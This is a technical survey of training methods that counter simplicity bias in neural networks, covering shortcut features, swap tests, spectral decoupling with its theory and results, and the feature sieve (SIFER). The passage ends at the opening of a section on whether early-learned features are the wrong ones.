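# Training methods that counteract simplicity bias and learn diverse features

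## What simplicity bias is and how it is tested

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels and to ignore other features that predict them just as well. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly measures the error on a batch of examples and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. Several researchers have credited the bias for the fact that networks large enough to memorize their training data still tend to find patterns that hold on new data. But it also makes networks fail when the simple pattern stops holding. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed training methods to counteract the bias, most of which push a network, or a set of networks, to learn more of the features in the data.

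The usual example is a classifier that learns to recognize cows from photographs in which every cow stands on grass. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) asks why a model would pay attention to the cow if the grass is enough to label every photograph. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a model can compute and that carries information about the label, so the cow's shape and the green background are both features. The shape is the intended feature, the one the designer wants the model to use. The grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is meant to work, for instance on a beach. New photographs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and photographs from a changed source are out-of-distribution. Plain training, also known as empirical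 risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss (the numerical measure of error) on the training data with no added term, so nothing in its objective favors the cow's shape over the grass.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of simplicity that later papers adopted. It measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary, the line or surface where a classifier's answer flips, needs to reach the best accuracy possible using that feature alone. If all positive examples have a value above 0.1 and all negative ones a value below −0.1, a single threshold separates them, so the boundary needs one piece. If positives and negatives alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces, so this feature is more complex, even though both features can classify perfectly.

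Shah and colleagues built synthetic data with one linear coordinate and 49 five-band coordinates, each fully predictive of the label. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used only the linear coordinate, even when there were 249 banded ones. The same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy when trained on the same number of examples without the linear coordinate, so limited capacity does not explain the result. Shah and colleagues also proved that, for a stylized version of the data, gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer ends with weights on the linear coordinate roughly √d times larger than those on the banded one, where d is the number of inputs.

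Networks can prefer a simple feature even when it is less predictive than the complex ones. In another experiment they added noise to the linear coordinate so that it could support at most 95% accuracy, while each banded coordinate still supported 100%. The networks relied on the noisy coordinate and scored about 95% on test data, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings.

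### MNIST-CIFAR and the swap test

The best-known experiment in the same paper uses images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Shah and colleagues stacked images from the two, joining a zero to a car in every image of the first class and a one to a truck in every image of the second. Either half is enough to tell the classes apart. The photographs are only slightly harder than the digits for a modern network to classify, and one trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

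The swap test shows which half of an image a trained network uses. It replaces one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly drawn image and leaves the other half and the label unchanged. Performance falls to chance if the network depends on the replaced half and stays the same if the network ignores it. The score measures how well a network's outputs separate the two classes, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is about chance. With the photographs randomized, all four standard image networks tested still scored 1.00. With the digits randomized, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.54, so the networks were using the digits and ignoring the photographs. The pattern was the same for three different choices of digits and photographs.

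Yunis uses a stricter version that replaces one half of the image with a half from the opposite class, so a network that relies only on that half gets every answer wrong instead of half of them. In this rerun, as expected, swapping the digits gave a small, plainly trained network nearly 100% error, and swapping the photographs did not change its error.

A swap test measures what a network's output depends on, but the network can also encode information that its output doesn't use. Researchers measure what is encoded with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen network's internal representation. Yunis's probe distinguished cars from trucks with 65% accuracy in networks whose outputs did not depend on the photographs, though Yunis suspects that the probe's size inflated the figure. Later claims that a method makes a network "learn" a feature sometimes rest on probes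 and sometimes on outputs. Higher probe accuracy does not establish that the network's predictions use the feature.

Swapping also requires someone to know the features in advance and be able to separate them. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give a definition that requires neither. Under this definition, a model f has simplicity bias if there is a projection P onto a few directions in input space such that f(Px₁ + P⊥x₂) ≈ f(x₁) for any two inputs x₁ and x₂, where P⊥ keeps everything that P discards. In other words, replacing the rest of an input with the corresponding part of another barely changes the output. The definition also requires that a separate model trained only on the discarded part does well, since otherwise there would be nothing useful to ignore. They proved that very wide one-hidden-layer networks behave this way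 on a broad class of data with one linearly separable coordinate. They also observed this behavior on photographs, which matters because the collages are artificial.

Shah and colleagues then found that larger networks, other standard optimizers, other activation functions, dropout and weight penalties did not change the networks' reliance on simple features. Ordinary ensembles, which average several independently trained networks, failed on synthetic data because every member relied on the same noisy linear coordinate and made the same mistakes, so ten networks scored the same 75% as one. Ensembles did help when all the features were equally simple, because different members then relied on different ones. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to cause errors, made networks more resistant to small alterations but did not get them to use the complex features. The synthetic data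 support that finding well, and the paper draws the same conclusion for MNIST-CIFAR, but there the accompanying table does not match the text. Starting from a network that already used the complex features did shift reliance somewhat. As of 2026, Yunis still knew of no generic solution.

Plain training stops at the first sufficient feature because gradient descent changes the weights in response to error. An example that the network gets badly wrong produces a large gradient, and so a large change in the weights, while one it already classifies correctly and confidently produces almost none. The simple feature is quick to learn, and once it sorts all the training images, little error remains to drive the learning of a second feature, however informative, which researchers call gradient starvation.

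### Complete and partial correlation

The difficulty of the problem depends on whether any training examples contradict the shortcut. Under partial correlation, some examples do, and they can be used to distinguish the shortcut from the intended feature. Under complete correlation, the shortcut predicts every training label, so no example can be used this way. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) illustrates both cases with rebuilt versions of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds. When the background matches the bird in about 70% of cases, the training set has 363 landbirds on water and 370 waterbirds on land. At 99%, it has 9 and 8, and at 100% it has none of either.

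Those few examples change what training can achieve. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) works out a condition for a linear toy model. Let β_s be the strength of the shortcut in the input, β_c the strength of the intended feature, and α the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. The shortcut wins when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

At α = 0.75, the shortcut has to be twice as strong as the intended feature to win. At α = 0.95, it has to be only about 11% stronger, and at α = 1, any advantage is enough.

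The amount of training data also affects which features a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description's length is the length of a rule plus N times the extra length per example due to the rule's imperfect predictions, where N is the number of examples. A simple shortcut is a short rule, but each exception to it adds length, so with enough data a more complex and accurate feature gives a shorter total description. On a digit task with adjustable features, the dataset sizes at which they predicted a switch from the shortcut to the complex feature correlated at 0.976 with those at which trained networks switched. Under complete correlation the shortcut has no exceptions, so on this account no amount of data would make the network switch.

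Networks may still fail to learn the more complex feature when the shortcut is only partly correlated with the label. In the noisy experiment of Shah and colleagues, the linear coordinate had exceptions, and the networks fitted most of them in training without learning the bands. Exceptions can nonetheless help a training method. Group reweighting methods, for example, give more weight to examples that contradict the shortcut, so they need some in the training data.

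### Why labeled data cannot settle the choice

When two features are completely correlated in the training data, the data cannot show which one the label is meant to describe, and no training method can remove this limit. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, illustrate it with photographs in which bird shapes and blue skies both predict the label "bird". The same photographs and labels could equally well train a sky detector. More examples from the same source, even infinitely many, would not help because they would repeat the coincidence. The usual check on held-out data would not help either, because a predictor that relies on the sky passes it. That predictor may even score higher than one that relies on shape, since shapes are often ambiguous.

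Preferring the more complex feature, on the idea that shortcuts are simple, is only a rule of thumb. It works on the collages and on some photographs, but Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, point out that in some datasets the simple feature is the best one. Marty and colleagues built a case where the complex feature, a set of watermarks that a network had to memorize, was unreliable. In that case, more data moved networks away from the intended feature, the digit.

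A training method can therefore widen the set of features that models learn, but picking the intended one requires additional information. Teney and colleagues list several sources of it, including a small labeled sample from the changed source, pairs of examples that differ only in the relevant respect, and an expert who inspects what each predictor responds to. A predictor here is one trained model, or one output head of a shared model, that fits the training labels. Many experiments skip this step and report whichever predictor scores best on the test data. This is called oracle selection, and it gives an upper bound on what any selection procedure could achieve.

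### The test sets

A small number of datasets recur throughout the literature.

- Colored MNIST comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9 when color predicts the label better than shape does. As *Fishr* (2021) sets out, a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, color agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of training images and in only 10% of test images, and a model that uses shape alone can reach at most 75%. Tiwari and Shenoy use a completely correlated version with red zeros and green ones.
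- The two-block collage is MNIST-CIFAR. Teney and colleagues extended it to four blocks by adding clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and street-view house numbers (SVHN), all four predictive in training. Each of four test sets keeps one block informative and randomizes the rest. Of 32 plainly trained networks with different random starts, none did better than about chance on any block except the digits.
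- Waterbirds, from Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pastes cut-out birds onto land or water backgrounds and asks whether the bird is a waterbird. The correlation is partial: *Mind the GAP* (2024) counts 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water among 4,795 training images.
- CelebA hair color asks whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond, with gender as the shortcut. Only 1,387 of some 24,000 blond training faces are men, while the other faces divide almost evenly. Results here and on Waterbirds usually take the form of worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut value the model handles worst.
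- BAR (Biased Activity Recognition) has photographs of six activities, each tied to one kind of place in training, such as climbing on rock. The test images move the activities elsewhere, for example to ice. The correlation is complete.
- PACS has seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Models train on three styles and face the fourth at test time, so it measures robustness to a change of style and has no single planted shortcut.

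### Where a method can intervene

Methods can influence which features a model learns at several points in training. A penalty can apply to the outputs, in particular the logits, which are the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. A method can also erase information that already predicts the label from the early layers, so that later layers have to use something else. When several predictors are trained together, a diversity penalty, a loss term that penalizes similarity between them, can compare their input gradients. These are the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, and they show what each predictor is locally sensitive to. Models can also be trained one after another, with each steered away from the weights or internal representations of earlier ones. Other methods change the optimizer or the data instead of the loss. Where unlabeled examples from the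 changed source are available, predictors that agree on the training set can learn to disagree on those examples.

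## Spectral decoupling, a penalty on the size of the logits

Spectral decoupling adds a penalty on the squared logits to the usual training loss. It needs only one model, no knowledge of the shortcut and about one extra line of code. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proposed it for two-class problems, where a network has a single logit ŷ that is positive for one class and negative for the other. With labels y of +1 and −1, the loss on one example is

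log(1 + e^(−yŷ)) + (λ/2)ŷ².

The first term is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product yŷ is the example's margin. When the network is right, the margin is positive and grows with the network's confidence. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so training without the penalty keeps increasing the margins. With the penalty, increasing a margin past some point raises the total loss.

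Suppose a network has learned one feature but still has some error on a particular example. Training can reduce that error by putting more weight on that feature or by adding a new one. More weight on the old feature also raises the margins of all the other examples that contain it, most of which the network already classifies confidently. This increases the penalty on the logits, so Pezeshki and colleagues expected spectral decoupling to favor new features.

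### How a strong feature starves a weak one

Their theory replaces the network with a linear approximation. When a network is very wide, its weights move so little in training that its outputs are nearly linear in them. The logits on the n training examples are then ŷ = Φθ, where θ is the change in the weights since the start of training and Φ holds the derivative of each logit with respect to each weight. Multiplying each row of Φ by its label and taking the singular value decomposition gives

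YΦ = USVᵀ,

where Y is the diagonal matrix of labels. In this theory, a feature is a row of Vᵀ, which is a direction in the space of weights. The singular value s_j is the strength of feature j, and the j-th column of U records how much of it each example contains. The network's response to the features is z = SVᵀθ. These features need not match anything a person would name, and one direction can mix the cow with the grass.

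Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j (dz_j/d(s_i²) < 0 at the end of training). Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly across examples and training minimizes cross-entropy with a little weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights). In a numerical check with two data points, they held the second feature's strength at 2 and raised the first's from 2 to 6, and the response to the second feature shrank.

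The theorem assumes a linearized network, two classes and two features. Ordinary networks also change their internal representations during training, so experiments on them test the method outside the theorem's assumptions. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When a small shift of the points let a straight line separate them, the network used only their horizontal position. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and a different optimizer did not change this. With spectral decoupling, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates and stayed farther from the points.

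### How the penalty removes the coupling

The derivation starts from cross-entropy with weight decay, (λ/2)‖θ‖², and then changes the penalty.

1. Give each example i a helper variable α_i between 0 and 1. If m_i is the example's margin, its cross-entropy equals the maximum over α_i of H(α_i) − α_i m_i, where H is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability α_i. The maximum is at α_i = σ(−m_i), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label, and it also measures how hard the example pulls on the weights.
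2. For fixed α, the best weights are θ = (1/λ)ΦᵀYα, a sum of the examples' gradients in which α sets each one's share.
3. Substituting these weights leaves a problem in α alone. Gradient ascent on it, with learning rate η, follows dα/dt = η[log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ)US²Uᵀα]. The matrix US²Uᵀ usually has entries off its diagonal, so the value of α for one example depends on its values for the others. Through this coupling, strong features suppress weak ones.
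4. Now replace weight decay with (λ/2)‖ŷ‖². Since ‖ŷ‖ = ‖SVᵀθ‖, the new penalty weighs on each direction in proportion to its squared strength. The best weights acquire a factor S⁻², which cancels the S² in the coupling matrix and leaves dα/dt = η[log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ].

Each example's α now evolves independently of the others. The cancellation requires a network flexible enough to set every training logit separately, because otherwise UUᵀ is not the identity matrix. The equations also describe the reformulated problem, whose path may differ from the one gradient descent takes through the weights, although the end points match.

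That end point is informative. Setting the last equation to zero and using α = σ(−m) gives

σ(−m) = λm,

so every example finishes with the same margin m, however strong or weak the features are. For λ = 0.1, m is about 1.63, which corresponds to 84% confidence in the correct label. The equation fixes the logits on the training examples, but it leaves open which features produce them.

### A linear example

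A linear model with two inputs shows when this matters. One input, the shortcut, has size 3 and the same sign as the label on 90% of the examples. The other, the intended feature, has size 1 and always has the same sign as the label. The logit is the sum of the two inputs' contributions. When the shortcut agrees with the label, both contributions favor the correct answer. On the remaining examples, the shortcut's contribution counts against it.

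In the first step of gradient descent from zero, the shortcut's contribution grows about seven times as fast as the intended feature's, because the shortcut is larger. But the penalized loss is lowest when both kinds of example have a margin of 1.63. The shortcut's contribution is added to the margin in one kind and subtracted in the other, so the margins can be equal only if that contribution is zero. The penalty therefore drives the shortcut's weight to zero, and the logit comes entirely from the intended feature.

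Weight decay of the same strength penalizes the shortcut only slightly, because the shortcut is a large input and needs only a small weight to move the logit. At the lowest loss, the shortcut now contributes about 1.3 to the logit and the intended feature about 1.2, so the model misclassifies every example where the two conflict.

If the contradicting examples are removed, the correlation is complete and only the sum of the two contributions affects the loss. Any split that adds up to 1.63 is equally good, so the penalty no longer favors either feature. Gradient descent from zero changes the two weights in the ratio of their inputs, 3 to 1. Each weight then multiplies its own input, so the shortcut contributes nine tenths of the logit, just as it would in plain training. If the shortcut reverses at test time, the model is wrong on every example. In the terms of Pezeshki and colleagues, this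 dataset contains only one feature, a fixed mixture of shortcut and intended feature, so it has no separate features to decouple.

### The failure on collages

Teney and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on their four-block collages, where every block is perfectly correlated with the label during training. The best of 32 networks scored 99.1% when the digits were the informative block. The best scores were 49.8% for house numbers, 50.7% for clothing and 49.9% for photographs, all about chance and no better than plain training. The same small architecture reached 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7% on these blocks when each was the only informative one in training, so it can learn them. The method they proposed in the same paper, which penalizes alignment between the input gradients of several predictors, did produce predictors for all four blocks.

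The linear example explains much of this result. Once the digits alone give an image a margin of m, its penalized loss is at its minimum and no gradient remains to make the network use a second block. Real digits do not give exactly equal logits, so some gradient must remain to even them out, but it was too weak to make the networks use anything else. The example also leaves out a difference in complexity between the blocks. Its two inputs are both linear and differ only in size, whereas photographs need a more complicated decision boundary than digits.

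This means the method can do less than Pezeshki and colleagues suggested. They described a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every game. A network can get every position right by learning either chess or the arrows. In their view, learning the arrows is harmless as long as the network also learns chess, and the book already contains the information needed for that. But if every best move has an arrow, the correlation is complete, as it is in the collages, so a network that has learned only the arrows can achieve equal margins.

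The penalty did slightly better on BAR, a dataset of activity photographs where the correlation is also complete. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.3%, with the penalty's strength chosen on the test set. A penalty on the size of the input gradients reached 63.7%, so the gain may come from regularization in general. Accuracy did not improve on PACS.

### Why equal margins help when the correlation is partial

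On data that a linear model can classify perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy converges toward the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. In the two-input example, that classifier uses only the intended feature, so plain training would eventually drop the shortcut even without a penalty on the logits. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that this no longer holds when the inputs also contain noise.

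One linear task has a shortcut of size 10 that is right 90% of the time, an intended feature of size 1 that is always right, and 298 inputs of pure noise. With plain training on 1,000 examples, a linear model reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Even after 50,000 passes through the data, it scored less than 40% on a test set where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. The model classified most training examples by the shortcut and memorized the contradicting ones by their noise, which doesn't help with new examples because their noise is different.

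Training favors this combination because it needs smaller weights. The shortcut needs only a tenth of the intended feature's weight to have the same effect on the logit, and with many noise inputs, the model can memorize the few exceptions using small weights. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if fewer than a tenth of the examples contradict the shortcut, the shortcut is large enough, and there are enough noise inputs. The result covers models with fewer weights than training examples, which many people would not expect to overfit. Weight decay does not solve the problem. In a version with about 800 inputs, the best setting raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger weight decay reduced accuracy.

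A second theorem in the same paper shows that, when there are more examples than inputs, a classifier that gives every training example exactly the same margin must put zero weight on both the shortcut and the noise. The proof requires at least one example that contradicts the shortcut and one that agrees with it. With spectral decoupling, the linear model reached 100% test accuracy on this task, and so did a small neural network on a similar one.

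Puli and colleagues argue that equal margins explain the success of spectral decoupling better than starvation does. The starvation theorem assumes that different training examples are nearly orthogonal in the linearized network. In their task, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value typically have an inner product of about 100, which is far from orthogonal, yet the penalty still works. The two accounts overlap, since the decoupled equations of Pezeshki and colleagues also lead to equal margins. But the equal-margin account makes it clearer that contradicting examples matter because they prevent the shortcut from producing equal margins.

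Puli and colleagues group spectral decoupling with three alternative losses under the name margin control. Each loss falls as the margin grows to some threshold, then rises.

- The stitched loss is ordinary cross-entropy up to a threshold u. Beyond it, the loss treats a margin of u + t as if it were u − t.
- The damped loss multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, and then applies cross-entropy to the product.
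- The log penalty replaces the squared logit with log(1 + ŷ²), which grows much more slowly for large logits.

Spectral decoupling in a linear model is the same as ordinary weight decay on whitened data. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) studies whitening, which centers the data, removes correlations between inputs and rescales them so that every direction has the same variance. For weights w and centered data, the average squared logit is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. After whitening, this is the squared length of the weights, which is what weight decay penalizes.

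Holstege and colleagues tested a linear classifier on whitened final-layer representations from trained networks. Worst-group accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds. It also rose significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut. They suggest that negation may not be a simple feature, which they define as a direction with large variance. Whitening reduces reliance on such directions whether or not they are shortcuts. These experiments change only the last layer, so they provide little evidence about which features a whole network would learn under the logit penalty.

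### Results on Colored MNIST and CelebA

Pezeshki and colleagues reported their best-known result on Colored MNIST. Spectral decoupling reached 68.4% accuracy on the test images, where color usually points to the wrong label, compared with 23.7% for plain training. A network trained on grayscale images, which cannot use color, reached 73.0%. Invariant risk minimization reached 67.1%, but it needs training data divided into environments where color and label are correlated to different degrees. Spectral decoupling used the same images without this division.

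The network trained with spectral decoupling still used color. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the reversed color, it scored 9.4%, the same as the network with plain training, so both were predicting from color. But the penalty made the network less confident. The entropy of the predictions, which is zero for complete certainty, was 0.41 with the penalty and 0.00 after plain training. Because color contributed less with the penalty, the digit could outweigh it when both were present. Invariant risk minimization scored 49.6% on color alone, about chance, so that network ignored color.

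These numbers come from settings tuned on the test environment, for both spectral decoupling and the methods it was compared with. The penalty chosen for spectral decoupling was very small, λ = 0.00002, and was switched on only after 450 training steps. Pezeshki and colleagues noted that ordinary overfitting begins at about that step, so it might be possible to choose the starting step without the test images, but they presented the result only as a sign that the penalty can influence which features a network learns. That caution is warranted because the argument from the linear example gives no reason to expect the network to favor shape here. Color is the more accurate feature in the training images, and a quarter of the labels are wrong, so neither feature can give equal margins.

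On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24% but lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%. Group DRO, which uses group labels in training, reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.78%. This experiment used a variant of the penalty, (λ/2)(ŷ − γ)², which pulls logits toward a target γ instead of zero. Each of the two classes has its own λ and γ, and these four values were selected for the best worst-group accuracy. The selected target was 2.5 for blond faces, the smaller class, and 0.44 for the others. Separate targets can correct for unequal class sizes as well as change which features the model uses, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

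The plain training baseline was also weak. When Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every method, plain training reached 72.8% on CelebA. That leaves spectral decoupling a gain of about 9 points instead of 43. They also used Waterbirds and CivilComments, where the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. For comparison, they ran Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

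The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The first number in each cell is for settings chosen using group labels in the validation data, and the second is for settings chosen using only class labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
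| Log penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Damped loss | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched loss | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |

All four margin-control losses beat plain training on all three datasets, with or without group labels for validation. None is best in every case, which fits the view that equal margins matter more than the exact form of the penalty. But the averages cover only two runs, and plain training on CelebA varied by more than 9 points between them. The four losses also had settings tuned separately for each class. Puli and colleagues introduced the separate settings because more than three quarters of the examples in each dataset belong to one class, and equal margins across both classes could lead a model to predict the larger class every time.

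Their account could also explain why tuning helps plain training so much. On CelebA, they tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Plain training exceeded 60% worst-group accuracy with only two, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight. The best plain run used a large learning rate and strong weight decay, and its loss was nearly the same on examples that agreed with the shortcut as on those that contradicted it. Puli and colleagues infer that such settings make training too unstable for margins to keep growing, which has a similar effect to penalizing large margins.

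### A test on medical images

Hospitals differ in their scanners, tissue staining and patients, so a network trained on data from one often does worse at another. In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) compared spectral decoupling with weight decay on this problem. They trained five networks per method to detect prostate cancer in small image tiles cut from tissue slides at Helsinki University Hospital, using the same random image alterations for both methods. For spectral decoupling, they used the simple penalty and chose λ = 0.01 using validation data from the same hospital.

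They then tested the networks on four sets of slides, each further from the training data than the last. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy by 0.35, 1.0 and 3.6 percentage points on the three sets from Helsinki, which covered a second scanner and a later group of patients. On 5,655 tiles from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, the gain was 9.5 points. Part of this difference came from staining, since adjusting the colors of the Dutch images to match the Finnish ones raised the accuracy of the weight-decay networks by 7.5 points. They still did worse than the spectral decoupling networks. These results are stronger evidence than the Colored MNIST result because λ was chosen without test data, but they concern a general change in image appearance rather than a known shortcut.

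In a separate experiment, Pohjonen and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding 16 small squares to 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones, which made the squares a predictor of benign tissue. In the test set, every cancerous image had squares and no benign image did. Accuracy was 75.2% with weight decay and 83.7% with the four-parameter variant of spectral decoupling, compared with 87.5% for networks trained with squares in every image. The simple penalty gave no improvement, although about 2,500 training images contradicted the shortcut. They tuned the variant's four parameters on the test set, and small changes to them removed much of the gain.

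The last experiment used a shortcut that arises in practice. Chest X-rays carry traces of the hospital that took them, such as position markers and the appearance of the image borders. Pohjonen and colleagues first trained networks to detect COVID-19 on X-rays in which positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals. They then added over 100,000 negative X-rays from a single hospital in Valencia, so recognizing the hospital was enough to label most negatives. They tested networks from both setups on a separate international collection and measured how well the scores separated the two classes, using the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance).

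| Training data | Weight decay | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives from the same hospitals | 0.778 | 0.812 |
| With most negatives from one hospital | 0.711 | 0.747 |

Spectral decoupling did better than weight decay on both training sets, but the added X-rays lowered both scores by almost the same amount (0.065 for spectral decoupling and 0.067 for weight decay). Pohjonen and colleagues concluded that the penalty had not prevented the networks from using the hospital as a shortcut, and that its advantage more likely came from greater robustness to changes in the images. They still recommended the penalty for every network intended for clinical use, but advised removing obvious spurious correlations from the training data first.

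## Suppressing the features a network learns first

Spectral decoupling fails on the collages because a network can satisfy the logit penalty with the digits alone. A more forceful approach erases the label information a network has already extracted, so that it has to learn other features. Tiwari and Shenoy do this in the early layers of a single network with the feature sieve (SIFER). They reason that simple features become available after a few layers and then spread through the rest of the network, where they interfere with learning complex ones.

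### How the feature sieve works

SIFER attaches a second, smaller classifier, the auxiliary network, to an intermediate layer of the main network. Training alternates between two kinds of step.

1. In an ordinary step, the main network trains on the labels, and the auxiliary network learns to predict the same labels from the intermediate layer. The auxiliary network's gradients stop at its own input. It can therefore use only features that the main network has already computed, and it does not reinforce them.
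2. At regular intervals, SIFER freezes the auxiliary network and updates the main network's layers below it, pushing the auxiliary output toward equal probability for every class.

The second step uses a forgetting loss. If there are n classes and the auxiliary network gives class k the probability p_k, the loss on one image is

L_f = −(1/n) Σ_k log p_k,

which is lowest when every p_k equals 1/n. With two classes, the loss is 0.69 at that point and 2.31 when the auxiliary network gives one class a probability of 99%. Its derivative with respect to the auxiliary logit for class k is p_k − 1/n, so it pulls hardest on images that the auxiliary network classifies confidently. These are the images on which ordinary cross-entropy has almost no gradient left.

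The uniform target matters because, with two classes, an auxiliary network that is always wrong carries as much information as one that is always right, and the upper layers could reverse its answers.

Four settings control what SIFER erases. Attaching the auxiliary network at a later layer gives it features that took more computation to produce, and making it deeper lets it extract more from the same layer. The forgetting weight sets how strongly the lower layers must suppress what the auxiliary network finds. The forgetting interval sets how many batches the main network gets for adapting between forgetting steps.

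Tiwari and Shenoy tuned these settings on validation data for ResNet-18, a standard image network whose main part consists of four modules in sequence. Besides BAR and CelebA, they used NICO, which shows animals in varied surroundings, and ImageNet-9, nine broad classes from the large photograph collection ImageNet. The search chose these values:

| Dataset | Attached after module | Auxiliary depth | Forgetting weight | Interval (batches) |
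|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, in-distribution validation | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 70 |
| BAR, out-of-distribution validation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| CelebA | 2 | 2 | 15 | 50 |
| NICO | 1 | 2 | 75 | 70 |
| ImageNet-9 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 70 |

SIFER's best forgetting weight varies by a factor of 25, so there is no obvious default. On ImageNet-9, the auxiliary network was placed just before the last module and was at least as deep as it, so the features SIFER erased there were neither especially early nor especially simple.

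### Erasing one feature and learning another

Tiwari and Shenoy tested whether SIFER could direct a network to a chosen feature by training on two datasets in which the features were completely correlated. One contained red zeros and green ones, and the other was the MNIST-CIFAR collages. They tuned the settings separately for each target feature, using validation images in which only that feature still predicted the label. The table gives test accuracy in percent when only the target feature predicts the label and when only the other feature does.

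| Dataset and target | SIFER, target only | SIFER, other only | Plain training, target only | Plain training, other only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits, shape | 99.5 | 58.1 | 57.0 | 92.2 |
| Colored digits, color | 99.6 | 52.4 | 96.3 | 49.2 |
| Collages, photograph | 62.4 | 48.9 | 58.1 | 100 |
| Collages, digit | 99.8 | 47.2 | 100 | 49.2 |

On the colored digits, SIFER switched the network from color to shape almost completely. On the collages, it stopped the network from using the digits, but accuracy from the photographs rose only from 58.1% to 62.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points across SIFER runs. A network that Shah and colleagues trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%. Suppressing the easy feature therefore did not ensure that the network learned the hard one.

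Results from linear probes are more favorable to SIFER. In a normally trained ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, probes could partly recover the photograph's class from the early layers, but less so from later ones. SIFER made the digit harder to recover from the early layers and the photograph easier to recover from the later ones. On CelebA, it made gender harder to recover and hair color easier. But the collage accuracies suggest that the network made little use of the photograph.

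### Results on photographs

The largest reported gains are on photographs with changed backgrounds or unusual appearances. On BAR, SIFER reached 65.75% accuracy with in-distribution validation data, compared with 35.32% for plain training. When Tiwari and Shenoy used a fifth of the test images for validation instead, the scores were 72.08% and 51.85%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ImageNet classifiers get wrong, networks trained on ImageNet-9 reached 39.98% with SIFER and 24.9% with plain training. On the CelebA images that contradict the shortcut, SIFER raised accuracy from 52.52% to 88.04%.

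In all these experiments, SIFER started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Such a network already has many features for recognizing objects, so the results are better evidence that SIFER changes which existing features a network uses than that it helps a network learn new ones. The ImageNet-9 classes are also part of the pretraining data. The starting point can matter a lot. In the same comparison on BAR, plain training after self-supervised pretraining (pretraining without labels) scored 60.88%, and against that baseline SIFER's gain would be about 5 points instead of 30. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness* (Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan, 2024) reports 32.6% on ImageNet-A for a plainly trained ResNet-18, about 8 points above the baseline that Tiwari and Shenoy used.

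### Are the early features the wrong ones?

The sieve is motivated by the assumptions that shortcuts are already present in the early layers and that the features a network finds first should be removed.

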